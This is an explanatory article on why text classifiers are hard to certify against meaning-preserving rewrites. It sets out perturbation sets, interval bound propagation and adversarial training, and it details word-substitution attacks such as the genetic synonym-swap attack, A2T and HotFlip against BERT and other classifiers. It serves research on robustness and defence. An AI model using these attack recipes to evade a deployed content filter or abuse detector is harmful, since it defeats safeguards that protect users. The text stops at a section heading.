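# Why it is hard to certify text classifiers against rewrites that keep the meaning

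## Text classifiers, perturbation sets and certificates

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed list of classes. Some classifiers filter spam, and others mark product reviews as positive or negative or pick out abusive comments on a forum. Most are neural networks trained on examples that people have labelled. They do well on ordinary text, but a trivial rewording can make them misclassify it. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, describe a classifier that marked a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative. It marked the review as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

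An engineer who relies on a text classifier might reasonably want a mathematical proof that its output will stay the same however anyone rewords a text, as long as the meaning is kept. Researchers can produce proofs of roughly this sort, but each proof needs an exact description of the rewordings it covers, and nobody has one that captures all the rewordings that keep a text's meaning. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that proposed laws would require to admit it is a machine when a user asks. Users may ask "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?", "Aren't you a chatbot?" or any of an indefinite number of other versions of the question.

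In a constructed example, a one-line review reads "This is a good film that never drags." The reviewer could have written "Well-made and briskly paced from start to finish" instead. The two sentences share no words, but any reader would call both positive. Changing "good" to "bad" in the original makes the review negative. Counting "well-made" as one word, the rewrite that keeps the meaning is eight word edits away from the original, while the one that makes the review negative is one edit away.

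### From text to label

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook chapter *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that the number of distinct words keeps growing with the amount of text, so a model with a fixed list of whole words would keep encountering words not on the list. Pieces of words can be combined to spell these new words. BERT, a network on which many classifiers build, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

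The network then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents it (768 numbers in BERT), and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, stress that the output lists are contextual, meaning that the same word gets a different list in each sentence, because every layer mixes in information from the rest of the text. Changing one word therefore also changes the representations of all the others, which matters for robustness.

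To label a text, the classifier needs one list of numbers for the whole text. BERT places a special marker before the first word, and a classifier can use the marker's final embedding as that list. It multiplies the embedding by a table of learned weights to get one score per class, then outputs the class with the highest score. A function called softmax can turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. As an invented example, if the review above scores 2.1 for positive and −0.4 for negative, softmax gives probabilities of 92% and 8%.

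The difference between the two scores, here 2.5, is the margin. A rewording that lowers the positive score by one and raises the negative score by one leaves a margin of 0.5 and the same output. A rewording has to push the margin below zero to change the output. With only two classes, the output depends on the sign of w·e(x) + b, where e(x) is the embedding of the text x, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, define a prediction flip as a paraphrase that gets the opposite sign from the original.

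### Attacks and certificates

In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is an input someone chooses so that the classifier's output differs from the label a person would give. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that this definition has proved difficult to work with, because a person must judge every candidate. Researchers therefore use a narrower definition. They take a test text x with a known correct label y, fix a set of changed versions of x, and assume that y is correct for all of them. This set is called the perturbation set, or budget, and is written B(x) below.

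Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard order of work for images: specify the allowed changes first, then ask for a classifier that does well on the worst of them. Write f(x) for the classifier's output. The classifier is robust at x if f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x), and its robust accuracy is the share of test texts at which this holds. (The term has a looser use as well. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, apply it to accuracy on any test data that differ from the training data.)

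Researchers can't compute robust accuracy by testing every permitted text, because longer reviews have too many. If each of the eight words in the constructed review had three permitted substitutes, B(x) would contain 4⁸ = 65,536 texts, which is manageable. A review with 52 such words would have more than 10³¹. In real film reviews, Jia and colleagues found a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Researchers instead bound robust accuracy from above and below.

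From above, they attack. A search program tries versions of x in B(x) until it finds one that the classifier gets wrong or it runs out of time. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the classifier still gets right afterwards. It can only be too high, since the search may have missed something. From below, they prove. A certificate is a proof that the output stays the same for every text in B(x), and certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier gets right with such a proof in hand. This figure can only be too low, since a classifier may be robust at a text where the proof method fails. Hence:

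certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The two bounds are more informative when the gap between them is small. Jia and colleagues trained the same type of network in several ways and tested each version on 1,000 film reviews. For the version trained to be certifiable, the bounds were 74.2% and 75.0%, which leaves eight reviews in doubt. For a version trained on ordinary reviews plus randomly altered copies, they were 0.3% and 35.2%, so neither the attack nor the proof succeeded on 349 reviews. A better attack might break all of these, or a better proof might cover them.

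A certificate covers texts that no one has tried, so it holds even against attacks that no one has yet invented. A failed attack does not give even a weak form of this guarantee. In the experiment with the 349 reviews, the attack kept 60 candidate texts over 40 rounds of search, so it tried only a tiny fraction of the 10³¹ possible texts. Mądry and colleagues note that in their own setting, too, one can never be certain that an attack has found the worst case.

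This is possible because a proof can work on the margin without checking the texts one at a time. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) state the problem as finding the smallest margin that the correct class has over any rival, anywhere in the perturbation set. If that minimum is above zero, the output cannot change. Finding it exactly is NP-complete and infeasible in practice for networks of ordinary size, so most methods compute an estimate that is guaranteed not to exceed the true minimum. In the invented example with a margin of 2.5, the review gets its certificate if a method can show that no text in B(x) lowers the margin by more than 2. If the method can only show that the drop is at most 3, there is no certificate, although the true worst case might be a drop of 1. "Not verified" therefore means either that a rewrite in the set changes the output or that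 the estimate was too loose. Some methods also rely on random sampling, so their certificates have a small stated chance of error, such as 0.1%.

### Why pixels have a budget and words do not

All of this depends on the choice of B(x). For images, where this research began, one choice has a reasonable argument behind it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If no pixel changes by more than the storage format would discard, a classifier should not respond differently. This suggests letting B(x) contain all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small ε.

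Even such a small budget lets an attacker change a classifier's output a lot. If a classifier multiplies n pixel values by weights and adds the results, nudging every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight moves the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. With ε = 0.007, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in one demonstration, the total moves by roughly 1,000 times the average weight size, while the picture looks the same.

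The argument is weaker when ε is larger or the budget is measured differently. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. But when ε is small, the precision of the data justifies the pixel budget, and that precision doesn't depend on the classifier.

In text, even the smallest possible edit, which replaces, adds or removes a character, is generally visible to a reader. Wang and colleagues observe that attacks on text therefore typically have to keep the meaning. Text is also discrete. Casadio and colleagues note that every point in the space of pixel values is an image, whereas sentences are separate items, with nothing halfway between the words "good" and "bad". Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari conclude that the norms used to measure changes to images cannot define a meaningful change to a text.

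Researchers instead use several distances that are easy to state. The most common is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. *AdaptDel* (2025) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) both give certificates for text over an edit-distance ball, the set of all texts within r edits of the original. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) uses synonym lists, so B(x) contains every text made by replacing any of the words in x with a listed synonym. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse another option, the set of all texts whose embeddings under a second model are close to the original's.

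Each of these is exact enough to support a proof. The difficulty is choosing a radius or list that suits the constructed review. At a radius of one word edit, the ball already contains "This is a bad film that never drags". At a radius of seven, it still excludes the paraphrase "Well-made and briskly paced from start to finish". A radius of eight includes the paraphrase, but also every other text of eight words or fewer, because eight substitutions and deletions are enough to produce any of them. A certificate at that radius would therefore prove that the classifier labels even "Dull, badly acted and far too long throughout" as positive.

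Careful makers can keep "bad" out of a synonym list. But to allow the paraphrase, the list would have to contain "well-made" as a synonym of "this", "and" as a synonym of "is", and so on for the remaining words.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if inputs with the same human label are always closer to each other than to inputs with a different one. Edit distance fails this test on the constructed review, where the version with the same label is at distance eight and the version with the opposite label is at distance one. The researchers also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, so specifying the ideal budget is as hard as solving the task. Given such a distance, one positive and one negative review would be enough to classify every other review without error, by giving each the label of the nearer one.

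### What B(x) leaves out and what it lets in

Two more sets help show what a certificate over B(x) is worth. Let M(x) be the set of rewrites that readers judge to say the same as x, whatever their wording or syntax. Let L(x) be the set of texts to which readers give the same label as x. Wang and colleagues distinguish keeping the meaning, which is a relation between two texts, from keeping the label, which is a relation between their labels. For the constructed review, "This is a good film with a superb soundtrack" is in L(x) because it is positive, but not in M(x) because it makes a different point. For sentiment, nearly all of M(x) lies inside L(x). This would not hold for a classifier that sorts formal from casual writing, because the label depends on the wording.

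Both sets depend on human judgement, and people do not always agree. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs*, Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed only when more than 70% of their human labellers chose the same new label, and they kept a separate class for inputs that nobody could sensibly label. Some texts near x will also have no sensible label, and these belong to no L(x).

Neither M(x) nor L(x) can replace B(x). Nobody can list the members of M(x) or write a rule that picks them out. L(x) is too large to be a useful target. If x is a positive review, L(x) contains every positive review, past or future, so a certificate over it would be a proof that the classifier recognises all of them. Researchers certify over B(x) because they can define it, and they hope that it resembles the set they care about, but it differs from that set in two ways.

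- **Rewrites in L(x) that B(x) omits.** "Well-made and briskly paced from start to finish" is one, for any synonym list and for any edit radius below eight. A certificate has no bearing on the classifier's output there, which may be right or wrong.
- **Texts in B(x) that lie outside L(x).** "This is a bad film that never drags" is one, for any edit radius of one or more. Attacks on real classifiers produce such texts too: readers gave the original label to only 71.86% of the attacked reviews that Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed them in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, against 88.78% of untouched reviews, and *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of attacked texts, has a filtering step to remove candidates whose human label had changed.

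The second departure is easy to miss in the usual definitions. Jia and colleagues, for instance, define their perturbation set as a set of pairs, each containing a changed text and the original label y, which no one rechecks. They chose their substitutions so that this label would probably still be right, but the formula for robust accuracy treats it as right by definition.

The phrase "the label changes" adds to the difficulty because it can mean either that the classifier's output changes, which is a flip, or that the human label changes. A flip is an oversensitivity error if the human label stays the same, as happened with "found" and "discovered". If the human label changes but the output does not, the classifier has made an overinvariance error. When "good" becomes "bad" and the human label changes with it, a flip is the correct response.

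A certificate guarantees that the classifier's prediction stays the same throughout B(x), even where the human label changes. This is the desired guarantee when B(x) stays inside L(x). But if the classifier correctly calls the constructed review positive and has a certificate for all single-word edits, the certificate guarantees that it will also call "This is a bad film that never drags" positive, which is an error.

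## How perturbation sets for text are built and used in training

Researchers define a perturbation set B(x) as all the texts that a given procedure can produce from x, rather than listing them individually. The best-known procedure, from 2018, replaces words with near-synonyms, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still reuse its settings.

### A synonym set, step by step

The recipe needs substitutes for every word in the vocabulary. Word embeddings can suggest candidates, since they give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. But standard embeddings such as GloVe, which a program learns from how often words occur near each other, also place opposites close together, because words like "expensive" and "inexpensive" appear in nearly identical sentences. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found both "cheaper" and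 "inexpensive" among the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive".

Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished embeddings to minimise the sum of three penalties. The distance d between two words is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so d is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Each known pair of opposites adds 1 − d to the total until the two are at right angles, and nothing beyond that. Each known pair of synonyms adds d. The third term penalises any increase in distance between words that started out close together, which largely preserves the rest of the space. Mrkšić and colleagues took 12,802 pairs of opposites and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from a paraphrase database and from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of relations between words. Afterwards the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced",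 "pricey" and "afford". The list contains no opposites, but "afford" can't replace "expensive" in any sentence, so the recipe also needs a check on context.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, combined the two in an attack on a classifier of film reviews. The attack picks a word at random, never a common article or preposition, and then takes four steps:

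1. Look up the word's eight nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted embeddings.
2. Discard any neighbour at a straight-line distance of more than 0.5.
3. Try the rest in the sentence and keep the four that a language model, a program that estimates how probable a stretch of text is, rates highest there.
4. Insert the one that most raises the classifier's probability for the wrong class.

A genetic algorithm repeats and recombines word changes, altering at most 20% of the words. It changed the classifier's label on 97% of 1,000 reviews that had been labelled correctly.

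In this search, each round starts from the text that the previous round produced. The attack could turn "film" into "picture" and then look up the neighbours of "picture", which might include "photo". Whether it can reach a given text therefore depends on the substitutions it has already made. A certificate needs a set that depends only on x, so Jia and colleagues changed the steps. They look up neighbours of the original word only and forbid a second substitution at the same position. They accept a substitute if it lowers the language model's log-probability for the passage, taken as the word and six words on either side, by no more than 5. With natural logarithms, that makes the passage at most about 150 times less probable. They apply this filter only in testing and allow all the neighbours in training, so that the classifier doesn't adapt to the quirks of one language model. Their definition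 also has no 20% limit, so every word may change at once.

The filter checks each substitute among the original words, not alongside other substitutes, so two substitutes that read well separately may clash when used together. But this makes the choices at different positions independent, so the size of B(x) is the product of the number of options at each position. With eight neighbours for every word, the eight-word review "This is a good film that never drags" would have 9⁸ = 43,046,721 versions, counting the original.

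Real film reviews have a median of 10³¹ versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹, both smaller than one might expect from the recipe. A review would reach 10³¹ if about 32 of its words had eight substitutes each and the others had none, and Alzantot and colleagues report that these reviews average 229 words. Many words never change, because 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used have no neighbour within the cut-off.

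### What 10²⁷¹ versions leave out

An attack that uses this freedom fully can change the style of a text considerably. Jia and colleagues report a review in which such an attack replaced 15 words, including three that turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". Each new word still occupies the same position as the word it replaced.

Even if every word of the constructed review had eight good substitutes, the resulting 43 million versions would not include "A good film that never drags", because that sentence has six words and every version has eight. They would also leave out "This film is good and it never drags". That sentence has eight words, four of them in their original places, but its second word is "film" instead of "is", and no list of synonyms for "is" contains "film". With fifty substitutes per word, the set grows to about 46 trillion texts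 and still contains neither sentence.

The same goes for the review with 10²⁷¹ versions. If its author adds a single "really", the result is not among them, because the versions differ only in word choice. The number of words, their order and the sentence structure stay fixed.

### Other ways to draw the boundary

Other methods relax some of these limits. One uses a masked language model, such as BERT, which is a network trained to fill in a blanked-out word from the words around it.

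| Kind of set | What it allows | What it excludes | What sets its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym list | Any mix of listed substitutes, one per position | Unlisted words, new word order, new length | Neighbours per word and distance cut-off, or the entries in a thesaurus |
| Masked-language-model proposals | Words that fit the gap | Words the model finds unlikely there | Number of proposals kept per gap |
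| Edit limit | Any permitted edits, up to a total of r | Every text that needs more than r edits | r, or a maximum share of words |
| Ball around the embeddings | Any shift of the embeddings no longer than ε | Longer shifts, including those to many real synonyms | ε |
| Sentence-similarity threshold | Texts whose embedding under a second model is close to the original's | Texts the second model scores as too different | The threshold |

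Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, note that counter-fitted neighbours tend to be synonyms but may not suit the sentence, while a masked language model proposes words that suit the sentence but may change its meaning. For example, both "good" and "bad" fit the blank in "This is a ___ film that never drags". Methods that use masked language models can also change the length of a text. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes one such attack, CLARE, which inserts and merges words as well as replacing them.

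An edit limit usually works together with another rule. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, start from a synonym list and permit at most r substitutions. A 200-word review with eight substitutes for each word has about 10¹⁹¹ versions without a limit, about 10⁷⁸ if at most 20% of the words can change, and 1,275,201 if at most two can. That last number is small enough for a program to try every version, and so to prove robustness without any theory. Yang and colleagues show that for any fixed r the work grows only as a power of the text's length, but the guarantee covers only versions with at most r substitutions.

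Perturbation sets defined by a limit on character edits include misspellings. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) describe attacks that insert, delete or swap letters in the most influential words and use edit distance to keep the result readable. They add that a spell-checker easily detects such changes.

A similarity threshold could allow a complete paraphrase, such as "Well-made and briskly paced from start to finish", if the second model rates it close to the original. But no program can list all the texts that pass. In practice, attackers generate candidates by swapping words and use the threshold only to discard some of them, so the set contains only word-swapped versions of the original.

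Implementations of the same attack can also differ. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of attacks, includes the 2018 genetic attack with its eight neighbours per word and its 20% limit on changed words, but it looks up the neighbours in a different family of counter-fitted embeddings and forbids changing the same word twice. Two researchers who both report accuracy under "the genetic attack" may therefore have searched different sets.

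### Training against the worst member

Adversarial training puts B(x) into the training objective. Let L(θ, x′, y) be the loss, a number that is large when the classifier with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability. A common choice is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the classifier gives "positive" 92% on the constructed review, the loss is 0.08, and if some rewording lowers this to 30%, the loss rises to 1.20. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the original texts. Adversarial training solves

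min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximization finds the version of each text with the highest loss under the current weights, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The worst version changes as the weights change, which may be one reason an early attempt failed. Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial reviews once, added them to the training data and trained a new classifier from scratch. It learned to label nearly all of those 1,000 correctly but was no harder to attack than the original classifier.

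No one can compute the inner maximum exactly over 10³¹ texts, so researchers approximate it.

Yoo and Qi designed an attack called A2T to be fast enough to run repeatedly during training. It ranks the words of a text by how steeply the loss changes with each word's embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Older attacks delete each word in turn and rerun the classifier, which can mean hundreds of runs for a long review. A2T then works down the ranking, trying to replace each word with its counter-fitted neighbours. It rejects a replacement if the part of speech changes or if a small sentence-similarity model scores the new text as too different. On 1,000 film reviews this took 5,988 seconds, against 17,268 for TextFooler, an established attack. Even so, Yoo and Qi attack only a fifth of the training texts in each pass through the data.

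After this training, A2T succeeded against a BERT classifier of film reviews in 12.7% of attempts, down from 42.9%. The training helped unevenly against attacks it had not used. The success rate of PSO, which takes its substitutes from a dictionary called HowNet, fell from 43.8% to 16.5%, but TextFooler's fell only from 85.0% to 66.0%. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler's success rate rose slightly, from 55.9% to 57.9%. When Yoo and Qi took the training substitutes from a masked language model instead, TextFooler's success rate on film reviews rose to 88.2%. They suspect that this model too often proposes words that change the meaning, so that the classifier trains on texts with the wrong label.

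**Gradient steps on embeddings.** A faster method shifts the text's embeddings, rather than replacing words, by a vector r of length at most ε, chosen to raise the loss. For small ε, the best r is close to ε·g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest. Computing g takes one extra backward pass through the network. The shifted embeddings generally don't correspond to any word, and the real synonyms may lie farther than ε from the original embeddings. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, tested this kind of training on film reviews. Against the genetic attack, two types of network were 20.1% and 36.7% accurate, compared with 1.0% and 7.0% after ordinary training.

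**Convex hulls of synonyms.** Dong and colleagues attribute the poor result to the shape of the ball. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and a word at (0, 0) had substitutes at (1, 1) and (2, 2). A ball of radius 1 around the word contains neither substitute. A ball just large enough for both has an area of about 25, nearly all of it irrelevant. The smallest upright box around the three points, the shape that Jia and colleagues use, has an area of 4. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all three points, is just the line segment between (0, 0) and (2, 2).

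Their method, ASCC, searches inside the hull. It represents each word as a weighted average of the embeddings of its permitted substitutes, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. A softmax turns any list of numbers into such weights, so gradient steps can adjust the numbers while the average stays inside the hull. An even blend of "good" and "decent" is not a word, so ASCC adds a penalty on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, to push most of the weight onto a single substitute. In one comparison, the penalty raised accuracy under an attack based on WordNet from 61.6% to 75.7%. With the full method, the two types of network reached 79.0% and 78.2% accuracy against the genetic attack.

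Neither approach produces a certificate. A word search, like any attack, may miss the worst member of B(x). The hull contains every permitted substitute, so the maximum loss over the hull is at least as high as the maximum over B(x), but gradient steps may not reach it. To get a certificate, Jia and colleagues train on a guaranteed overestimate of the loss, computed with interval bounds.

### Sets in work from 2025 and 2026

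Much recent work on robust training still uses the old synonym sets. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, penalise a bound on how strongly the output can respond to each number in the input. *S-GBT*, by Bouri and colleagues, adds a penalty on how quickly that response can change. In their main experiments, both papers use the eight nearest neighbours of each word within a distance of 0.5, and both leave deletions and other changes of length to future work. Bouri and Saoud also point out that real attackers have no reason to keep to the defender's list of synonyms.

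The abstract or introduction of each of these two papers reports "certified" accuracy, with 84.3% on film reviews in the first and 90.7% on sorting Yahoo! Answers posts by topic in the second. But these figures match the accuracy left after the PSO attack, so they are not lower bounds. The 90.7% also counts only posts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Its ordinary accuracy was 63.3%, so it would get about 57% of all posts right under attack. *S-GBT* compares its 90.7% with 67.3% for the older method. That is the same figure as in the 2025 paper, which describes its sample only as random test texts. If the older figure counts all of those texts, the newer method is about ten points worse on this test, not 23 points better.

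Other recent work trains on whole-sentence rewrites from a language model, which do change length and structure, with mixed results. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one round of paraphrasing kept its performance on test texts paraphrased once or twice, and that a second round in training added little. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares paraphrases with embedding shifts, word and token swaps, and inserted content. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains, and the paper's combined method omits it. The results probably differ partly because the first study tested its detector on paraphrases, while the second also tested against other kinds of change.

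Using a language model to write the rewrites also changes what the perturbation set B(x) means. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains a detector for harmful instructions hidden in documents. For each hidden instruction, a language model writes three new versions in each of seven styles, and is told to preserve the goal of the attack. Removing duplicates and unusable replies leaves at most 21 rewrites, which are generated once and reused throughout training. This set can include sentences that no synonym list would produce. But it is defined only by what the language model happened to write, so there is no general rule that a proof could use to cover other rewrites, and running the detector on all 21 would certify it only for those 21.

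## Proving that no word substitution changes the output

Giving a word and all its substitutes the same embedding would make a classifier immune to synonym swaps, but Jia and colleagues found that, with their substitute lists, this would lose too much information. Substitutes have substitutes of their own, and the chain that starts at "good" eventually reaches "bad". Merging whole chains would put 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words into one group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The classifier therefore needs separate embeddings for a word and its substitutes, and a proof has to show that the output is the same for all of them.

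Jia and colleagues built such a proof with interval bound propagation, a technique developed earlier for image classifiers. It replaces every number in the network's calculation with a range that contains the number's value for every permitted version of the text. A program computes each layer's ranges from the previous layer's, so one pass through the network gives a range for the score.

### A range for every number

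The calculation starts by bounding the word embeddings. Let S(i) be the set of words allowed at position i, including the original word. For each coordinate of the embedding, the program finds the smallest and largest values among the words in S(i). These limits define a box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the embeddings of all the allowed words.

Four rules then cover most of what a text classifier computes. In the table, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the inputs.

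| Operation | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum a·z + b | m − r | m + r |
| Rising function g(z) | g(l) | g(u) |
| Product z₁z₂ | smallest of l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂, u₁u₂ | largest of the same four |
| Softmax weight of item c | exp(l_c) / (exp(l_c) + sum of exp(u_j) over the other items) | exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + sum of exp(l_j) over the other items) |

In the first row, m = a·(l + u)/2 + b is the output at the centre of the box, and r = |a|·(u − l)/2, where |a| is the list of weights without their minus signs. A weighted sum is largest when every positive weight multiplies an upper limit and every negative weight multiplies a lower one, which gives m + r. The second row covers functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In the third row, if one number lies between −1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, the products of their limits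 are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product of the two numbers lies between −4 and 8. A softmax weight is largest when its own input is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits.

With two classes, a positive review is certified if the lower limit of its final score is above zero. With more classes, a text is certified if the lower limit for the correct class exceeds the upper limit for every other class.

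In an invented example, the review is "good film", and the only substitutes are "decent" for "good" and "movie" for "film". The embeddings are (2, 1) for "good", (1, 2) for "decent", (1, 0) for "film" and (0, 1) for "movie". The classifier adds the embeddings of the two words, doubles the first number of the sum, adds the second number and subtracts 2.

The box for the first word runs from 1 to 2 in both directions, and the box for the second from 0 to 1, so each total lies between 1 and 3. The centre gives m = 2·2 + 2 − 2 = 4, and the half-widths give r = 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. The score therefore lies between m − r = 1 and m + r = 7. Because this whole range is above zero, the classifier provably labels all four versions as positive.

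The four actual scores are 5, 4, 4 and 3. The range contains them all, so the bound is sound, but it is three times as wide as it needs to be. That extra width prevents certification if the classifier subtracts 4 instead of 2. The actual scores are then 3, 2, 2 and 1, all still positive, but the range runs from −1 to 5. The lower limit of −1 would require both totals to be 1, and no permitted review has those totals. "Decent movie" has the lowest first total but also the highest second total.

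Each later layer can add more slack. Suppose two units both compute the same number t, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the rule for weighted sums gives a range from −1 to 1 because it uses only the two ranges, not the fact that the numbers are equal.

### Training on the bound

Jia and colleagues reduce the slack by including the bound in the training objective:

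(1 − κ) · (loss on the original text) + κ · (highest loss that the ranges allow)

For film reviews they set κ to 0.8. In the example where the classifier subtracts 4, the original review scores 3 and has a loss of 0.05. The true worst version scores 1 and has a loss of 0.31, but the lower limit of −1 gives a loss of 1.31. The objective is therefore 1.06, and most of it comes from the gap between the lower limit and the true worst score. Training can reduce the objective by raising the scores, or by changing the weights and embeddings so that the ranges fit more closely.

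An extra layer that transforms each word's embedding separately, before the program draws the boxes, makes this easier. If such a layer computed twice the first number plus the second, "good" and "decent" would become 5 and 4, and "film" and "movie" would become 2 and 1. The ranges would be 4 to 5 and 1 to 2, and adding them and subtracting 4 would give the exact range of the score, 1 to 3. Jia and colleagues reached 72.5% certified accuracy on their development reviews with a layer of this kind, and no more than 52.2% without one.

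Training also has to start with boxes of zero size around the original words and expand them gradually. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by about five points.

Jia and colleagues tested three kinds of network on 1,000 film reviews from IMDB. The simplest averages the word embeddings. A convolutional network (CNN) processes short windows of neighbouring words, and an LSTM processes the words in order while updating a running summary. Each cell below gives certified accuracy, then accuracy under the genetic attack, in percent.

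| Training | Averaged embeddings | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 / 9.6 | 0.1 / 7.9 | 0.0 / 6.9 |
| With randomly substituted copies | 3.5 / 34.6 | 0.3 / 35.2 | 0.0 / 33.0 |
| On the worst-case bound | 68.9 / 70.5 | 74.2 / 75.0 | 63.0 / 64.7 |

Training on the bound makes the classifier more robust and its robustness provable. Against the robustly trained CNN, the genetic attack relied much less on changing many words at once, and it either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

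Robust training lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The robustly trained network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

A classifier could also get certificates without becoming robust in any useful sense by basing its output on words that have no substitutes, because their boxes have zero size. To limit this, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary from the reviews. But nearly half of the words in the vocabulary have no neighbours either, so some of the certified accuracy could still come from words the attacker was not allowed to change.

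### Checking the bound against exhaustive search

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) applied the same technique to a smaller set of changes and limited the number of substitutions. Because of this limit, they could test every permitted text on some datasets and find the true robust accuracy.

To allow at most three substitutions, Huang and colleagues use a single region for the whole text, because separate boxes for the words would allow every word to change at once. Let x be the embeddings of the original text, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the changes that three single substitutions make to them. The text with all three substitutions has the embeddings x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃, which is the average of x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃. A region with corners at x and at x plus three times each single change therefore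 contains every text with up to three substitutions. For the eight-word review "This is a good film that never drags", with eight substitutes per word, 65 corners enclose 30,529 texts. The program puts each corner through the first layer, finds the lowest and highest value of each output, and passes these ranges through the remaining layers.

One experiment allowed up to three typing errors in sentences from film reviews, each replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Adversarial training produced a classifier that was 74.9% accurate under an attack called HotFlip, but exhaustive search showed that its accuracy under the worst allowed errors was only 25.8%. For example, HotFlip failed to change the output on "you've seen them a million times", but exhaustive search found that typing "sern" for "seen" changed it. A classifier trained on the bound was 73.1% accurate under both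 tests. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2%, about five points lower than the adversarially trained classifier's.

With up to three synonym substitutions, adversarial training did almost as well as training on the bound, with a true robust accuracy of 74.6% against 76.5%. The synonyms gave only up to 5,136 versions of a sentence, compared with up to 1,436,026 for the typing errors, so an attack was less likely to miss the versions that the model misclassified. This is some evidence that an attack is a less reliable guide to robustness when the set of versions is large, which is also when exhaustive search is impractical.

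Exhaustive search can still give partial answers. In *TextVerifier*, Sun and Ruan (2023) look for the smallest number of word substitutions that changes a classifier's output. Their program tries all single substitutions, then all pairs, then all triples, and stops when the output changes. Meanwhile, an attack looks for any set of substitutions that changes the output, then undoes the unnecessary ones. Even if the program stops early, the two searches give valid lower and upper limits on the smallest number needed. For one Yelp review, the limits were 1 and 9 after the single substitutions and met at 3 after the triples.

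This search needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on BERT as well as on small networks. By the time it had tried all pairs of substitutions, it had changed a BERT classifier's output on more than 850 of about 900 correctly labelled texts, or roughly 94%. The search settles a text only by finding such a change, so it would have taken much longer on a more robust classifier. For a 200-word review with eight substitutes per word, raising the limit from two substitutions to three multiplies the number of versions by more than 500. Sun and Ruan limited both the length of the texts and the number of synonyms.

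### Transformers

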